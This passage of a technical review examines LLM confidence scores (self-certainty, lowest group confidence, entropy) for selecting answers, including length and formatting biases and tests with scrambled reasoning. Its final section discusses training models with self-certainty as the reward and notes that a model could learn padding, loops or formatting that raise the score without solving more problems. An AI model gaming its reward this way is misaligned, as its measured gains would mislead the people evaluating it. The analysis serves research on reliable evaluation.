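Another way to look for length bias is to compare the scores of many sampled answers with their lengths. Two such comparisons seem to disagree. Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty has almost no relation to length, while the other confidence scores favor longer answers. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found that the lowest group confidence favors shorter answers and adds no information about correctness beyond what length provides.

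### A scatter plot of scores against length

Kang and colleagues plotted each score against the length, in characters, of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to LiveBench-Math, with 64 answers per question. Every score except self-certainty indicated higher confidence for longer answers, while self-certainty stayed roughly level. They suggest this is one reason self-certainty selects answers better than the other scores. They also conclude that a model can't raise its self-certainty just by writing longer, meaningless reasoning.

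The plot only weakly supports that conclusion, because it combines the answers to all the questions. Hard problems tend to get longer answers and lower self-certainty, and this could hide a preference for longer answers to the same question. Suppose the answers to an easy question are 400 and 800 characters long and score 17.0 and 17.4, while the answers to a hard one are 1,200 and 1,600 characters long and score 16.8 and 17.2. Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is zero. But the longer answer to each question scores higher, so best-of-n would return it.

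The plot also includes only answers the model generated normally, so it doesn't show how deliberate padding would affect self-certainty. By the earlier arithmetic, stock phrases and copied text should raise it. In Kang and colleagues' appendix, one response to the problem about the price of 16 glasses gives a step-by-step solution and then repeats it in the JSON field. Its self-certainty is 17.81, compared with 17.13 for a response that gives its reasoning once. The longer response is also the correct one, so we can't tell from this pair which difference raised the score.

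The trend for the other scores is easier to believe, since question difficulty should work against it. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda et al., 2025) reports the same trend for perplexity and mean entropy in translation, summarization and grade-school math, even though both scores are averages over tokens. On GSM8K, longer answers were less often correct, yet they received higher confidence on both scores.

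### Mallappa's audit

Mallappa sampled 16 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, for each of 200 problems from MATH500 (a subset of MATH) and 300 from GSM8K. Each of the 8,000 chains had a limit of 8,192 tokens, which 17.7% of chains hit on MATH500 and 4.0% on GSM8K. Mallappa left out chains without an answer when comparing scores, because a score could otherwise do well just by ranking those chains last.

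The table gives the within-question AUROC of three scores, before and after Mallappa removed the effect of length. The last score comes from a classifier trained on how much of the variation in token confidence is fast and how much is slow.

| Score | MATH500 | MATH500, length removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | – | 0.636 | – |
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.486 | 0.625 | 0.520 |
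| Trained classifier | 0.566 | 0.509 | 0.644 | 0.601 |

Counting tokens did better than lowest group confidence on MATH500, by 0.130 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.257), and about equally well on GSM8K.

To remove the effect of length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from the scores and from the logarithms of the chain lengths, leaving only differences within a problem. Mallappa then fitted a single line to all the problems to predict score from log length, and computed the AUROC from the residuals. For example, suppose doubling the length lowers the predicted score by 0.83. After the adjustment, a 4,000-token chain ranks above a 2,000-token chain that scored 12.0 only if the longer chain scored more than 11.17, so it would rank first with a score of 11.5 but second with 11.0.

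After this correction, lowest group confidence was no better than guessing on either test, so it added no information beyond length. It could still be informative on its own. Uncertainty may cause a model to write more, in which case length is partly a result of low confidence, and correcting for length also removes some of the useful information in confidence.

The fitted line could also remove too much because wrong chains tend to be longer and less confident, so some of the slope may reflect correctness rather than length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) removes the effect of correctness before measuring the correlation between answer length and a confidence score based on the first token. On the trivia test PopQA, this adjustment shrank the correlation for a Llama model from −0.16 to −0.02. On TriviaQA, the correlation was still about −0.18 after the adjustment. In Mallappa's MATH500 data,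 the correlation between lowest group confidence and length was −0.53 within problems and still −0.50 among correct chains, so correctness can't explain most of it.

The audit is limited to one small model at one temperature. Its AUROC uses only the 96 GSM8K problems and 31 MATH500 problems that had both correct and incorrect answers, and only about 120 of the 3,200 MATH500 chains reached a wrong answer. The interval for the corrected MATH500 figure runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so a modest signal remains possible. The GSM8K interval is tighter, from 0.463 to 0.575. Fu and colleagues reported their gains for much larger models and harder problems, and Mallappa doesn't claim that their method fails there.

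Token confidence contained some information that length didn't explain. Confidence fluctuated slightly more rapidly from token to token in incorrect chains, and the trained classifier kept an AUROC of 0.601 on GSM8K (interval 0.543 to 0.657). A simpler score based only on the fastest fluctuations kept about 0.55 on both tests, but combining it with length did no better than length alone.

None of the scores reliably improved the final answers. Mallappa ranked each problem's chains by one of the scores, kept between 6% and 75% of them, and took a vote among those. Accuracy ranged from 89.0% to 92.0% on MATH500, compared with 92.0% for a vote among all answered chains, and from 87.7% to 93.3% on GSM8K, compared with 91.0%. In a larger comparison, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence across eight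 models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after a correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted vote gave a different answer from the majority vote in only 1.5% of cases.

### Why the lowest window falls as a chain grows

A longer chain has more windows in which its score can drop, even if its reasoning is good. If window averages were independent and normally distributed, the lowest of three would typically be 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten would be 1.54 below.

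The size of this effect depends on how much the window averages vary. Confidence drifts slowly, staying high or low over long stretches, so averaging removes much less of its variation than it would if each token's confidence were independent of its neighbors'. With independent values, averaging 2,048 tokens would shrink the standard deviation by a factor of about 45, and even the lowest window would be close to the mean. Mallappa measured the drift with a power spectrum, which shows how much of a signal's variation is slow and how much is fast, and found that slow changes dominated, in a pattern close to 1/f noise.

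To test this explanation without comparing different chains, Mallappa took chains of at least 6,144 tokens and computed the lowest group confidence over increasingly long opening sections of each. On MATH500, it fell by an average of 0.74 as the section grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. Shuffling the tokens' confidence values within each chain, which keeps the values but destroys the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. Randomizing when the highs and lows occur, while keeping the spectrum, gave a fall of 1.10. On GSM8K, the fall was 0.40 in the real chains and 0.75 in the scrambled chains that kept the spectrum.

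A signal that drifts this much would therefore produce a fall at least as large as the real one, even without a breakdown in the reasoning. The drift may still be meaningful, since a low stretch could be a passage that is hard for the model. Confidence might also decline steadily over a chain, and neither kind of scrambling can distinguish a steady decline from random drift.

The minimum can't explain everything, because a chain shorter than 2,048 tokens has only one window, so its score is its mean confidence. Of the answered chains, 44% on MATH500 and 75% on GSM8K were this short. Shorter windows didn't solve the problem. On MATH500, a running average that mostly reflects the last few hundred tokens raised the AUROC from 0.585 to 0.684, still below the 0.715 for length. On GSM8K, no window shape or length that Mallappa tried beat the original.

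Scoring an answer by its minimum confidence may help against loops, but it also penalizes sound long answers. Early stopping has the same problem, because a long chain has more chances to fall below a fixed threshold. In Mallappa's simulations on MATH500, halving the tokens by sampling fewer chains gave 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the best rule that stopped chains when their confidence dropped. On GSM8K, the two approaches were about equal.

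### Why the two studies differ

The two results are compatible because Kang and colleagues' is for an average score and Mallappa's is for a minimum. Mallappa didn't test self-certainty, but the nearest equivalent in the audit, mean top-20 confidence, had a correlation with length of only −0.08 among correct MATH500 chains, compared with −0.50 for the minimum. On that test, taking the minimum created most of the preference for short chains, and the average was nearly as flat across lengths as in Kang and colleagues' plot.

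On the easy problems of GSM8K, however, mean confidence also fell as chains grew longer, with a correlation of −0.50. Most of those chains fit in a single window, so taking the minimum over windows can't be the cause. Averaging therefore doesn't guarantee that a score is independent of length.

How answers are compared probably matters too. Mallappa's AUROCs compare chains for the same problem, while Kang and colleagues' plot mixes answers to different questions. As the four-answer example shows, a flat plot could hide a preference for shorter or longer answers.

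The type of model is another possible reason. An ordinary model may write a longer answer because it spells out more routine steps, which are easy to predict. A reasoning model often writes a longer chain because it flags a result as possibly wrong and starts again, and its confidence drops at words such as "Wait".

Althoubi's results count somewhat against this explanation, at least for the link between length and correctness. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning chain, so the two modes can be compared within the same model. On open-ended math, output length predicted correctness about equally well in both modes. Length achieved its highest AUROC in the study, 0.965, on a model with no reasoning training, though a figure that high may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. Althoubi attributes earlier reports of a difference between reasoning and ordinary models to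 whether the answers were multiple-choice or open-ended.

But a likelihood score can mean different things depending on whether a model's reasoning mode is on. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a higher log-probability for the final answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. The relationship between a score and length or quality may therefore differ between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Settling this would require comparing all the scores on the same pools of answers, within each question and for both kinds of model. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

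### When a preference for short chains is a bias

A preference for short chains can help a selector, because short chains are often better. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers per question from four reasoning models. They compared the answer with the shortest chain, the answer with the longest, and a random one, leaving out chains that hadn't finished within the token limit. The table gives the average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT.

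| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| R1-670B | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

The three competitions have 90 problems in total, so QwQ's gain over a random chain is only two problems, while LN-Super's is about 14. The losses from picking the longest chain are large for every model. Picking the shortest chain also saves computation, because the system can stop all the other chains as soon as one finishes. This method beat majority voting when there were few samples, but voting did better for three of the four models when there were more. A vote among the three shortest chains beat an ordinary vote for nearly every number of samples.

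This advantage holds only among answers to the same question. When Hassid and colleagues divided the problems into three groups by difficulty, LN-Super's correct answers averaged 5,300 tokens on the easy problems and 12,400 on the hard ones. Its incorrect answers to easy problems averaged 11,100. Ranking answers to different questions by length, shortest first, would therefore place a typical incorrect answer to an easy problem above a typical correct answer to a hard one.

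Long reasoning chains may be less accurate because they contain more failed attempts, rather than because they are long. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) generated 16 chains per question and found that shorter ones were generally more accurate, but that accuracy was more closely related to the share of steps spent on abandoned attempts than to length. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "but" and "wait" as signs of backtracking, and found 95 per correct chain and 352 per incorrect chain for R1-32B on the math tests.

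If quality is measured by correctness, lowest group confidence has a length bias on MATH500, because it gave longer chains lower scores even among correct answers. This bias was useful because the shorter chains were also more likely to be correct. But a program can get the same kind of benefit by counting tokens, which doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

The same bias would hurt wherever the better answer is longer. This may be the case for the hardest third of the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, where Hassid and colleagues found that correct answers were on average as long as incorrect ones for one model and slightly longer for the other three. It may also be the case for summaries, since Vashurin and colleagues found that the longer summaries in their test were slightly more faithful to the source. Essays and advice may also need length to be complete, and a selector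 tuned on math competitions would penalize them for it.

Measuring the bias in open-ended writing is harder because the grader may also be biased by length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that when both the uncertainty score and the grader are biased by length, the score can look better or worse than it is. Length alone, used as the uncertainty score, did quite well when the graders measured word overlap or similarity in meaning, but came last when a language model judged the answers. Mallappa and Althoubi avoided this problem by using questions whose answers a program can check.

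### Scores corrected for length

Vashurin and colleagues propose a correction that works with any uncertainty score. They fit a straight line that predicts the score from output length, then subtract the prediction. For translation, where quality hardly depends on length, they do nothing more. For math and summaries, they also use graded examples to fit a line that predicts quality from length, and add that trend back. The corrected score should then depend on length only as much as quality does.

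The GSM8K results use the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much average answer quality improves when a system discards its most uncertain answers. A random uncertainty score gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| Perplexity | 0.30 → 0.38 | 0.25 → 0.36 |
| Mean entropy | 0.34 → 0.40 | 0.29 → 0.40 |

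Before the correction, the summed log-probability beat perplexity for both models. Shorter answers to these problems are more often correct, so the sum benefited from its bias toward short text, and dividing by length removed that advantage. After the correction, perplexity and entropy were clearly better than the sum.

Vashurin and colleagues add back a trend that predicts accuracy from length, so some of the gain may come from length itself. They don't report how well that trend would do alone. Their test also ranks answers to different questions, so the fitted lines reflect both question difficulty and answer length. For best-of-n, the line would have to be fitted to differences between answers to the same question, as in Mallappa's audit. No one appears to have tested a selector corrected in this way.

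Uncertainty scores are increasingly tested with some control for length. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) checks whether a model's entropy keeps moving in one direction from one reasoning step to the next. Longer chains have more steps at which entropy can change direction, and the pattern held in 81.2% of chains with up to three steps but only 64.7% of those with six or more. After controlling for length, the score still correlated weakly with correctness (0.18 across 300 chains).

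Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, multiply the mean entropy of a reasoning chain by a measure of how closely the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning matches words for doubt. They take this measure at one fixed position rather than adding or averaging over the chain. The combined score beat established alternatives for three reasoning models on four tests, both in ordinary comparisons and in ones that controlled for length. It is designed for deciding whether to trust a single answer and requires access to the model's internal activations, so it isn't a direct replacement for the scores used in best-of-n.

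Without such a control, even a good result is hard to interpret. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small neural network to predict correctness from the sequence of token confidences, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Mallappa. The network separated correct from incorrect chains better than tail confidence did, and weighting votes by its output raised accuracy on GSM8K from 93.3% to 94.1%. Confidence near the end of a chain was the most informative. One of their analyses used only the last 2,048 tokens of chains at least that long, so the network couldn't simply count the tokens it received. But they don't compare the network with a token count, which did as well as lowest group confidence on GSM8K in Mallappa's data.

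## Tests of whether certainty rewards formatting and fluency

An answer's certainty score can depend on the kind of text it contains as well as its length. A model's predictions are usually more certain for a closing bracket than for a noun, so an answer with more brackets may get a higher average score without being any better. Researchers have studied this by measuring which tokens get high scores, and by altering the text or the scoring model to see whether selection gets worse.

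### Which tokens get high scores

Zhou and colleagues measured certainty at each token in 660,480 answers, which averaged about 10,000 tokens. Five open models (Qwen3-8B and 32B, GPT-OSS-20B, and two versions of Gemma 4) each answered the 258 questions in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond 512 times. A program sorted the tokens by the characters in them, and the table gives the results averaged over all models and tests. The last column converts the mean maximum log-probability into a typical probability for the model's top choice.

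| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Top-20 confidence | Negative entropy | Typical top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 42% | 11.7 | −0.54 | 77% |
| Punctuation and formatting | 23% | 15.3 | −0.24 | 89% |
| Mathematical symbols | 20% | 16.4 | −0.16 | 93% |
| Digits | 15% | 19.5 | −0.05 | 98% |

Ordinary words scored lowest in every model on every test, whichever of the four certainty scores Zhou and colleagues used. (The fourth is the logit gap.)

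Confidence also varies with a token's position within a word. In two-token words, average top-20 confidence is 12.2 for the first token and 18.2 for the second. In four-token words, the averages are 11.5, 17.3, 18.0 and 18.5. The first token largely determines the word, and the remaining tokens complete its spelling. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found the same pattern in token entropy. The lowest-entropy tokens in reasoning chains tend to be word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas, while the highest-entropy tokens connect one part of the reasoning to the next.

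Digits probably score highest because most are copied from the question or an earlier line, or follow from a calculation the model can do. This makes it hard to call the whole effect superficial, since a low-probability digit may well be an arithmetic mistake, even if an unlikely line break is probably harmless.

### How formatting raises an average

An answer of 100 tokens, of which 80 are ordinary words, 10 are punctuation and 10 are digits, would score 12.83 if each token had the average top-20 confidence for its kind. Putting the same sentences into a bulleted list with bold phrases would add 25 formatting tokens at 15.3 each and raise the score to 13.32. A competing answer with a score of 13.0 would therefore beat the plain version but lose to the formatted one. The maximum log-probability would also rise, from −0.224 to −0.202.

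The size of the effect depends on what the answer already contains, because a token raises the answer's average only if it scores above that average. The reasoning chains in this data are full of symbols and digits and average about 14.6, so another 25 formatting tokens per 100 would add only 0.14, while the same number of extra digits would add about 1.0. Formatting should therefore matter more in prose than in mathematics, assuming the token averages carry over to prose, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test. Long technical words should also raise the average, since a four-token word averages 16.3 per token.

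The example also assumes that the new tokens don't change the scores of the others. In practice, a list marker changes the model's predictions for the tokens that follow, and the first word after a bullet may be less predictable than a word in the middle of a sentence.

*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) altered real text, but measured perplexity rather than certainty. It used GPT-2 Large to score passages from good Wikipedia articles. Removing only the last punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690. Even the first increase is large for a change that hardly affects the quality of a passage.

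Those averages are not very reliable because a few short passages have enormous perplexities. In another part of the experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the last token of each passage once, and the average fell from 412 to 235 even though perplexity rose for 70% of the passages. The result for longer repeats is much more reliable, since repeating the last ten tokens three times lowered perplexity for every passage and brought the average down to 14.

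### Whether token types distort the choice

Zhou and colleagues showed an effect on tokens, but they didn't compare the formatting of the highest-scoring answers with that of the others. Their study therefore doesn't show that selection changes the style of the answers a user sees. If all the answers to a question have about the same mix of words, symbols and digits, the token effect raises all their scores equally and doesn't change which answer is selected.

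Two of their checks suggest that the mix of token types does little harm on these tests. In the first, they averaged the logit gap separately for each of the four types and weighted the four averages equally, so that an answer could no longer gain by having more digits or punctuation. If the mix had been adding a lot of noise, this should have made the score much better at picking out correct answers, but the within-question AUROC rose only from 0.615 to 0.626, and it fell for one of the five models.

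The second check left some tokens out of the average. Dropping the digits and a small group of unclassified tokens raised the AUROC of top-20 confidence by 0.005, and dropping the later pieces of words and numbers raised it by 0.002. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance. Pathak and colleagues likewise built their confidence score from only the least probable tokens, reasoning that many high-probability tokens are generic, but using the mean log-probability of the whole answer instead gave nearly the same rankings (a correlation of 0.983).

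So token types explain little of why these scores select badly in math and science. The checks are weaker evidence about essays or advice, where one draft may be a plain paragraph and the next a page of headings and bullets. They also measure only correctness, so a selector could always choose the more heavily formatted of two correct answers without changing its AUROC.

### Easy questions and correct answers

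Certainty scores are better at predicting which questions a model can answer than which of its answers to a question are correct. In the table, the first column of numbers gives the within-question AUROC. The other two give the chance that, of two questions, the one the model answers correctly more often also has the higher average score. Random scores would again give 0.5. "Mixed" questions are those with both correct and incorrect answers.

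| Score | Correct or incorrect answer | Easier or harder question | Easier or harder, mixed questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.666 |
| Top-20 confidence ("self-certainty" in the study) | 0.615 | 0.733 | 0.661 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 | 0.608 |
| Maximum log-probability | 0.528 | 0.659 | 0.606 |

The within-question averages combine models with very different results. Top-20 confidence scored 0.672 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B. Negative entropy was close to useless for four of the models and worked well only for the smaller Gemma, where it scored 0.666.

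The two better scores both take account of the runner-up tokens. This fits the suggestion that unlikely tokens carry information about correctness, but the useful ones seem to rank fairly high. In a separate set of answers, comparing the top token with the third most probable gave an AUROC of 0.614, comparing it with the eleventh gave 0.625, and going down to the hundredth added almost nothing. The test didn't cover tokens ranked far below the hundredth, on which self-certainty mostly depends.

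Part of the advantage between questions arises because that comparison includes questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong, which are easier to tell apart. The within-question measure can use only mixed questions, which the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. When both use the same mixed questions, the gap for top-20 confidence shrinks from 0.119 to 0.046, and its confidence interval (−0.011 to 0.105) includes zero. For negative entropy and maximum log-probability, a gap of nearly 0.08 remains.

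There are also good reasons to expect a real difference. A hard problem can make a model uncertain in every attempt, and averaging 512 attempts gives a steady estimate of that uncertainty. Two attempts at the same problem share its vocabulary, notation and difficulty, and may differ by a single error among 10,000 tokens. After the error, the model continues from the wrong result, and the text that follows can be quite predictable. So a wrong answer may contain only a few uncertain tokens among thousands of confident ones.

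The position of the useful information within an answer supports this account. Over the first 1,000 tokens, the logit gap ranked questions almost as well as it did over the whole answer (0.723), but it distinguished correct from incorrect answers to the same question no better than chance (0.500). Over the last 1,000 tokens, the latter figure was 0.626. Removing the final answer from those tokens barely changed it (0.628), which suggests that the ending doesn't help only because it contains the final answer in a standard format.

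Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, report more favorable results for token probabilities. They tested five open models on three sets of math word problems and found that the probabilities of the final-answer tokens were almost always close to 1, whether or not the answer was correct. Token probabilities averaged over the whole response differed slightly but consistently between correct and incorrect responses. These averages also matched the models' accuracy better than the answer-token probabilities did for every combination of model and problem set, though some confidence intervals overlap.

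This is evidence against the view that the scores measure only surface fluency. But Ma and colleagues evaluate the scores across a whole set of problems, so a score that only separated easy problems from hard ones would also do well. The scores could still be only weakly related to which answers to a given problem are correct.

Self-certainty is a weak signal, so it works poorly for best-of-n selection. With 256 answers per question, Zhou and colleagues got an average accuracy of 73.85% by choosing the answer with the highest self-certainty, compared with 78.71% by majority voting. On AIME 2025 the gap was 10 points. Weighting votes by self-certainty rank gave 79.63%, another example of voting compensating for a weak score.

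Zhou and colleagues propose using each signal where it is strongest. Their method samples answers until 32 have openings with high enough confidence, up to a limit of 256, so hard questions tend to get more attempts. It then weights the votes by the logit gap over each answer's last 500 tokens. This reached 79.54% and generated 82% fewer tokens than majority voting with 256 answers. Most of the saving doesn't require a certainty score, since a plain vote among 32 answers generated even fewer tokens and reached 78.27%.

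### Scrambled and hidden reasoning

In January 2026, researchers tested whether confidence scores depend on the logic of an argument or only on the fluency of its sentences. They took ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini on five tests: MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond, and the logic tests LogiQA and AR-LSAT. They then disrupted the links between the reasoning steps, recomputed the scores, and checked whether the highest-scoring answer was still correct as often as before. They graded each response on its original final answer, so the disruption could change only which of the ten was selected. Zhou and colleagues cite this experiment as earlier work that controlled the content of the reasoning.

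They disrupted the reasoning in several ways. They masked the scoring model's attention so that it couldn't use earlier steps when it scored a later one, and a stricter version hid the question as well. In another test, a much weaker model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did the scoring. They also shuffled the steps, had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each step separately, and cut off the end of the reasoning.

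Accuracy barely changed in most cases. With earlier steps hidden, Qwen's average over the five tests rose from 48.66% to 49.41%, and Llama's fell from 29.05% to 28.69%. The researchers concluded that the scores depend little on logical structure and mostly reflect local fluency or familiar answer formats.

The apparent exception, Phi's fall from 38.78% to 31.88%, is almost certainly a copying error. Phi's "original" accuracies on four of the five tests match Qwen's to the second decimal place. The paper's other tables give different figures for Phi, which average 31.88%, so hiding the earlier steps made no difference to Phi either.

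A more serious problem is that each of these accuracies is an average of three scores that often moved in opposite directions. The table shows each score separately, averaging the paper's detailed results over the three models and five tests.

| Score used to select | Original | Steps shuffled | Scored by the 0.5-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 38.7% | 38.3% | 36.5% |
| Mean log-probability | 33.7% | 34.7% | 36.6% |
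| Entropy | 37.1% | 37.4% | 35.7% |
| Average of the three | 36.5% | 36.8% | 36.3% |

With the small scoring model, accuracy fell 2.2 points with self-certainty and rose 2.9 with mean log-probability, so the average over the three scores hardly changed. In the clearest case, Llama's answers to MATH-500, the average stayed at 36.0%, while accuracy fell from 46.2% to 38.0% with self-certainty and rose from 21.0% to 33.6% with log-probability. Shuffling had little effect on accuracy with self-certainty on average, but it cut Qwen's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 52.0% to 44.4%. The claim of insensitivity therefore holds less well for self-certainty than for the three scores together.

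### What stable accuracy can mean

Where accuracy was stable, the reason may be that it hardly mattered which answer was chosen. Suppose a model always solves 455 of 500 problems, never solves 15, and solves the other 30 half the time. Picking answers at random, as a score reduced to pure noise would, gives 94% accuracy, and picking them perfectly gives 97%. No change to the score can lower the expected accuracy by more than a few points.

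Qwen's results on MATH-500 are similar. Its accuracy was 95.6% with self-certainty and 93.2% with the mean log-probability, a difference of only 2.4 points between two quite different scoring methods. Yet the researchers tried paraphrasing and truncation only on this combination of model and test. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy with self-certainty by 0.2 points, or one problem out of 500.

Self-certainty selected about as well from a short opening as from the full reasoning, which would also be expected if selection made little difference. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, scores from the first 1,000 tokens of Qwen3-8B's answers barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, with a within-question AUROC of 0.505. The tests and the scores differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

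On other tests, the unaltered scores may have been too weak for altering them to reduce accuracy much. On GPQA-Diamond, selecting among Phi's answers with the unaltered scores achieved 24.9% accuracy, only one percentage point above the 23.9% expected from choosing at random.

The GSM8K figures are harder to believe. Qwen scores 94% on the competition problems in MATH-500 but only 36% on GSM8K's grade-school arithmetic. Llama scores 27%, whereas in experiments by Kang and colleagues a single usable sample from the same model was correct 82% of the time. The software may have failed to recognize many correct answers. Those questions would then count as wrong whichever answer was selected, which would make accuracy look stable. Another set of results for the same study puts Phi's accuracy on GSM8K at 81% to 86%, not 32%.

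Better measures would have been the within-question AUROC before and after each disruption, or the share of questions on which the selector changed its choice, each reported next to the accuracy of a random pick.

Even if the score is stable when the steps are reordered, it can still detect some mistakes by looking at one step at a time. The line "17 × 3 = 41" is wrong without any context, and a model that sees only that line may assign it low probability. Insensitivity to step order would show that the score uses local evidence, which includes arithmetic as well as fluency. The concern still applies to errors that only the earlier steps can reveal, such as correctly computing the area of the wrong triangle.

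Reward models seem to be more sensitive to this kind of damage. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that removing the problem statement hardly changed the rewards, while altering numbers, disrupting the reasoning or cutting it short changed them significantly. The two results are not directly comparable, because Xu and colleagues measured changes in the scores and the other study measured the accuracy of selection. Shuffling could greatly lower the scores of all ten answers without changing their ranking.

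### Subtracting the local part

The researchers behind the January experiment also proposed a remedy, which they call the contrastive causality metric. It takes the ordinary score of an answer and subtracts a fraction α of the score computed with the earlier steps hidden:

contrastive score = R − α·R_masked

The paper sets α to 0.5, so an answer's contrastive score is its self-certainty minus half its self-certainty with the earlier steps hidden. Suppose two answers both have a self-certainty of 17, and hiding the earlier steps lowers the first to 14 and the second to 16. Their contrastive scores are 10 and 9, so the first wins, because more of its certainty depended on those steps. The idea resembles the correction for "I don't know" replies in dialogue.

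Selection by the contrastive version of self-certainty was correct only slightly more often than selection by plain self-certainty, 39.11% against 38.72% averaged over the three models. It did better on three tests and worse on GSM8K and AR-LSAT. The largest gain, 1.54 points on GPQA-Diamond, comes to nine questions out of 594. In a second table, which varies α, the average gain at α = 0.5 is only about 0.1 points, and Qwen does slightly worse with the contrastive score than without it at every value tested.

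The contrastive score was more sensitive to disruption, as intended. Shuffling the steps lowered its accuracy by 1.0 point on average, and using the small scoring model lowered it by 4.0 points. Both drops were about twice those of plain self-certainty. This sensitivity alone doesn't make it a better selector, because subtracting two closely related scores removes much of what they share and leaves their noise. The difference could therefore be more fragile without tracking the logic any better. On AR-LSAT, an analytical reasoning test where the order of steps should matter, shuffling raised the contrastive score's accuracy from 19.3% to 22.2%.

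## Training models to raise their own certainty

Best-of-n can only choose among the answers a model writes. Training on a confidence score changes what the model writes, so it can move the model toward text that was rare or absent in the original samples. If the score favors padding or loops, the model may learn to produce them in a long enough training run. Several groups have trained models this way, mostly to improve reasoning without answer keys.

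### How a confidence score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer gets a reward, and an update makes answers with higher rewards more probable. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) use self-certainty as the only reward and call the method Intuitor. In their main runs, the model writes seven answers to each math problem. An answer's advantage is its self-certainty minus the average of the seven, with the result divided by their standard deviation. The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. This within-group comparison is called GRPO and works with any reward. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, with weight β, is meant to limit how far the model drifts.

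*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does the same with negative entropy. One of the three methods in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does too.

Subtracting the group average makes the reward compare only answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues point out that certainty scores are weakest at this comparison. Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies small differences. If seven answers have nearly the same self-certainty, the highest still gets a full-sized advantage, whether it is a better answer or just has more predictable punctuation.

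### The gains

Accuracy still rises, often by a lot. The table gives percentages from Zhao and colleagues, who trained each model on MATH problems, once with self-certainty as the reward and once with an answer key.

| Model and test | Before training | Self-certainty reward | Answer-key reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.2 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 9.0 | 53.0 | 56.0 |
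| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, CRUXEval-O | 23.6 | 41.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MATH500 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 43.6 | 47.6 | 49.4 |

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the test questions themselves, without the answers, using negative entropy as the reward. Its score rose from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024. Agarwal and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without labels matched or outperformed models trained on 60,000 labeled examples.

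### How much of the gain comes from certainty

Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on grade-school arithmetic rose from 0.2% to 71.1% after a few dozen updates. It can't have learned arithmetic in so few updates. The original model handled chat-style prompts badly and often wrote repetitive nonsense, so most of the improvement must come from learning to answer in the expected way.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, separated format from correctness for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, using self-certainty as the reward. Before training, the model reached the right answer on 291 problems but put 31 of those answers in the wrong format. After 20 steps (a step is one update) it reached the right answer on 289 problems, with only one in the wrong format. Measured accuracy had risen by almost six points while the number of problems solved had slightly fallen. After 40 steps the number was down to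 261. (The paper's text gives 235, apparently because two columns of its table are swapped.)

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested the format explanation by rewarding Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only for correct formatting. They also tried a random reward of 0 or 1. The averages below cover GSM8K, MATH500, AMC (another math competition), AIME and GPQA.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.2% |
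| Correct format only | 52.8% |
| Random | 52.8% |
| Self-certainty | 55.5% |
| Agreement with the majority answer | 55.9% |
| Negative entropy | 57.7% |

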